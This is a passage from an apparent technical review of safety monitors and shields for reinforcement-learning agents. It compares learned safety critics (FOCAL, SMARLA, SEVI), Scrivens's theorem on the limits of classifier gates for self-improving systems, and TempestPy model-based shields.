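| Swimmer, speed limit | 0% | – | 20.3% | 0% |
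| Drone, running | 13% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 26% |
| Car, circling | 16% | 12.5% | 21.9% | 44% |
| Ant, circling | 26% | 22.1% | 31.2% | 47% |

These error rates are high for a method that met the cost limit on every task in the benchmark. In the main results, the circling car even has an average cost of zero, which doesn't fit with 16% unsafe steps, so the two figures presumably come from different runs.

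The false alarms are more certain to be errors. The critic raised an alarm when it rejected all 16 candidates because it predicted a violation even with the best possible behaviour afterwards. If no violation followed, that prediction was wrong.

When the critic classifies a state as safe and a violation follows, the policy's later actions may be the cause. The test labels every step before a violation as unsafe, however early, so the critic may have been right that the agent could still avoid the violation, and the policy may have made its mistake 200 steps later. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates reflect both the critic and the policy's later actions.

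They also retrained FOCAL on only the 20% of recordings with the lowest cost, which contain fewer violations. The agents stayed within the limit on all three tasks, but reward on the benchmark's scale fell from 0.83 to 0.27 for the one-legged Hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 for the Ant. It hardly changed for the HalfCheetah. Training on fewer violations seems to have made the Hopper and Ant agents more cautious, though the critic's errors in this test are unknown.

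### Predicting the failures of a finished agent

Classification is easier if the agent has stopped learning. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) monitored trained agents whose policies no longer changed and involved no random choices. The monitor uses only the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward for each action. It groups states with similar Q-values, which reduced about 425,000 recorded states in Cart-Pole to 1,659 groups. A random forest, a collection of decision trees, then estimates the probability of a violation from the groups visited so far in the episode. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that probability passes 50%.

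The monitor was tested on 1,000 new episodes of each of three tasks. In Cart-Pole, the cart must stay on the track. In Mountain-Car, a weak car must not roll off the left edge while it builds up speed to climb a hill. In the third task, a car must drive on a three-lane highway without a collision.

| Task | Unsafe episodes in training data | Violations caught | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
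| Cart-Pole | 215 of 2,200 | 99 of 99 | 11 (1%) | 104 steps |
| Mountain-Car | 279 of 2,200 | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 74 steps |
| Highway | 222 of 4,000 | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 3 steps |

The standard versions of Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car are deterministic after the start, so with a fixed policy the same start always leads to the same end. The monitor only has to recognise which kind of episode is under way. On the highway, the outcome also depends on other cars, some of them out of sight. The monitor missed a third of the collisions there, but its average precision and recall were still about 97% because most of the episodes being averaged were safe.

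*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also describes a monitor for robot policies in use. The monitor raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's actions are unusually uncertain, and it still predicted 91% of failures. A version that needs only one of these signs is more sensitive and reacts sooner, but it raises more false alarms.

### What a fixed policy or fixed data solves

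SMARLA's training data came from the same fixed policy it later monitored, so its labels didn't go out of date and the states didn't shift. That was enough for near-perfect predictions in two simple games, but it couldn't supply the missing information about other cars. FOCAL's data were also fixed, but they came from other policies. Its agent learned to act differently from the recordings, so the critic had to judge actions the data covered less well. Fixed data therefore remove distribution shift only if they come from the policy the classifier will judge.

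The comparison can't show how much of the error each cause explains, because SMARLA's results are per episode, FOCAL's are per step, and the tasks differ. A better test would measure one classifier on one task, first while the policy is changing and then after it has stopped changing.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) comes closer to the online case. It trains a safety critic on recorded failures and recoveries, then uses the critic while a robot arm learns. For each action, the critic outputs a risk estimate and a measure of how little evidence supports it. If either is too high, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over. The critic needs only one network, so it is faster than an ensemble.

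On two simulated tasks and one real task, plugging in a USB connector, the method had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than an earlier recovery-based method. Shithil and Liu also tested the critic's predictions separately, and it predicted which trajectories would be unsafe better than the others they compared. This makes it more likely that the critic contributed to the reduction in unsafe events. They don't guarantee that the method will prevent violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

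### An argument against relying on classifiers for ever

Even at a small error rate, a classifier's mistakes add up if it keeps making decisions indefinitely. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) develops this argument for systems that keep modifying themselves. In each round, the system proposes a change to its controller's parameters, the numbers that determine how it acts, and a gate accepts or rejects the change. Here, "unsafe" describes a changed controller rather than a state.

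Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change in round n, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens asks for

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

If the first sum is finite, the gate has a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change. A constant error rate of 1% does not meet this condition because its sum grows without limit. If the second sum is infinite, the system keeps accepting improvements.

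The theorem states that no classifier can meet both requirements if δₙ is at most c/nᵖ, with p greater than 1. It has these conditions:

- Safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that no region of the features the classifier uses contains safe changes without unsafe ones.
- The two groups are not too different. Formally, their Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions, is finite for some order above p/(p − 1).
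- Both distributions stay the same from round to round.

The proof rests on the inequality

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where β is less than 1 and C depends on how different the two groups are. Suppose their features follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. One valid choice is then β = 0.75 and C = 4.48. If the permitted error rate is 0.01/n², the acceptance rates for safe changes add up to at most 0.37 over all rounds. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would on average accept less than one.

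Scrivens points out that the proof no longer works if the error rate falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n). The sum of the error rates is still finite in that case, and the best classifier may meet both requirements, so the theorem doesn't rule out classifiers in general.

Another result also covers these cases, but only for a limited number of rounds. With the same bell curves and a total error budget of 1, the acceptance rates for safe changes can add up to at most 9 over 100 rounds, 33 over 10,000 and 87 over a million. A gate that accepted half of all safe changes without error would reach a total of 500,000 over a million rounds.

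### Eighteen classifiers and a provable bound

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested 18 classifier configurations on a 240-parameter controller that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. In each round, a random change to the parameters was proposed. Only about 19% of the changes to a safe controller left it safe.

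All 18 classifiers failed. A fixed neural network accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, so it was hardly better than guessing. A network retrained every 50 rounds rejected everything after round 42. A deeper network classified all of its 1,000 training examples correctly but still accepted many unsafe changes in the test.

These results are better evidence about the classifiers than about the theorem. A test of a few hundred rounds can't show that a sum is infinite, and a constant error rate always violates the first requirement. Some of the classifiers also used all 240 parameters, which in this simulation fully determine whether a controller passes the safety test. Safe and unsafe controllers therefore don't overlap in those parameters, and the theorem doesn't apply. Those classifiers probably failed because 1,000 examples were too few.

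Scrivens's alternative is to prove that small changes are safe. Suppose a tested controller always keeps at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing the parameters by one unit moves its path by at most L. Any change smaller than

r = m / L

is then safe. In the experiment, m was 0.326 and L was estimated at 44.57, so r was about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes without an error.

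But these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to classify. The bound accepted no changes of the original size. To get further, the system moves to the edge of the safe region, tests the controller there and calculates a new bound. On a simulated two-jointed arm, ten such stages improved the reward with no false acceptances. With obstacles added, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks.

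Those errors were possible because L was estimated from sampled changes and multiplied by a safety factor, not proven. Scrivens also calculated provable values of L for the obstacle task. For a controller with 17,408 parameters, the estimated safe region had a radius more than 700 times that of the provable one. Even the provable guarantee covers only the starting points and targets tested beforehand.

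Like a classifier, the bound is a yes-or-no rule applied to proposed changes. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses the distance from a tested controller, and no changes within a certain distance are unsafe. This suggests that whether the theorem applies depends more on the information the gate has about the system than on whether it is called a classifier.

### Does the argument carry over to states?

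A robot's safety classifier may have to judge millions of states and actions. If the scores FOCAL's critic gives to safe and unsafe steps followed two bell curves of equal width, its error rates in the drone and circling tasks would put the centers of the curves roughly 1.1 to 1.9 standard deviations apart. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 unsafe actions in a million steps and its operator accepts missing one of them. A classifier with that separation would have to catch 99.9% of unsafe actions, and would then permit only 2% to 12% of safe ones. If the centers were five standard deviations apart, it would permit 97% of safe actions at the same catch rate.

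The trade-off carries over, but the impossibility doesn't follow as easily. Scrivens's first sum leaves out how often unsafe proposals occur. If a robot proposes 100 unsafe actions in its first week and that number halves every week, a shield that misses a constant 10% lets through 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. The total stays finite only if the number of unsafe proposals keeps falling towards zero, and it didn't for the Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues while they were still learning.

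The distributions also change during online learning, and the classifier can get better features, for example from a new sensor. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions. This extension requires that the groups never become too different and that, for error rates of the form c/nᵖ, the permitted rate falls faster.

Whether safe and unsafe states overlap depends on what "unsafe" means. If it means that failure is unavoidable, every fully observed state in a deterministic world is either safe or unsafe, so a perfect classifier exists in principle. A camera image that doesn't show how slippery the floor is could still come from either kind of state. If "unsafe" means that a failure followed, a state from which the robot falls four times in ten will sometimes be labeled safe and sometimes unsafe.

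### Shields computed from a known model

If the designer knows how the environment works, a program can calculate which actions are unsafe before the agent takes its first step. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that does this for agents written in Python. The designer supplies a model of the environment, a safety rule such as "never touch the lava", and a risk threshold.

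For each state s and action a, the tool calculates

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (lowest possible risk from s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. If an action has a 10% chance of ending in lava and otherwise leads to a square with a lowest possible risk of 2%, its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 11.8%. A shield with a threshold of 5% blocks it. If every action is above the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one.

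The calculation needs no recorded failures. If the model is correct, the calculated risks are too, including those of failures many steps ahead, and there are no mislabelled examples or forgotten dangers. When other agents are present, the tool can calculate the risks for their worst possible behaviour.

The threshold doesn't limit the total risk of an episode, though, because each risk is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that takes 100 separate risks of 1% has a 63% chance of at least one failure, even though the shield permits every step. A threshold of zero avoids this problem but may leave no permitted action in a noisy environment.

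Pranger and Könighofer tested the shields in MiniGridSafe, their extension of a popular set of grid worlds. In one world, the agent could slip from tilted tiles into lava. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early and had only a few accidents, while an agent without a shield learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in. In another world, an opponent patrolled the grid. With a threshold of zero, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, whereas an agent without a shield never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

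### A model or a record of failures

MiniGridSafe generates the model automatically from the definition of the grid world, so the two match by construction. No such definition exists for a real robot on wet tiles, so someone has to write the model in a specialised language, decide which details matter for safety, and translate sensor readings into the model's states. Pranger and Könighofer call constructing accurate models a "formidable challenge".

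Their tool also lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems. A robot with twelve joints, each modeled at ten angles, has a trillion possible postures, even before counting speeds. Shields built from a learned model, such as those of Brorholt and colleagues, have the same limit.

Leaving out everything irrelevant to safety can make the model much smaller. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes computing shields from such a reduced model. For example, a model used to keep a delivery robot from hitting a wall may need only the robot's distance from the wall, speed and braking power, not the position of every joint. A model of walking without falling is harder to simplify because nearly every joint matters.

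A wrong model can be worse than an inaccurate classifier, because the shield's calculations don't reveal the error. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the shield will keep permitting the same dangerous action no matter how often the agent falls. A classifier that keeps learning can use those falls to correct its estimate.

I expect a computed shield to be worth the modelling work for a chemical tank whose equations are well understood and where even one rupture is unacceptable.

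A classifier is more practical for a robot hand learning to turn a pen, because drops do little harm and the contact between fingers and pen is hard to model. A delivery robot could use both, with a computed shield to keep it from hitting walls and a classifier to keep it from falling, but the guarantee would cover only collisions with walls.
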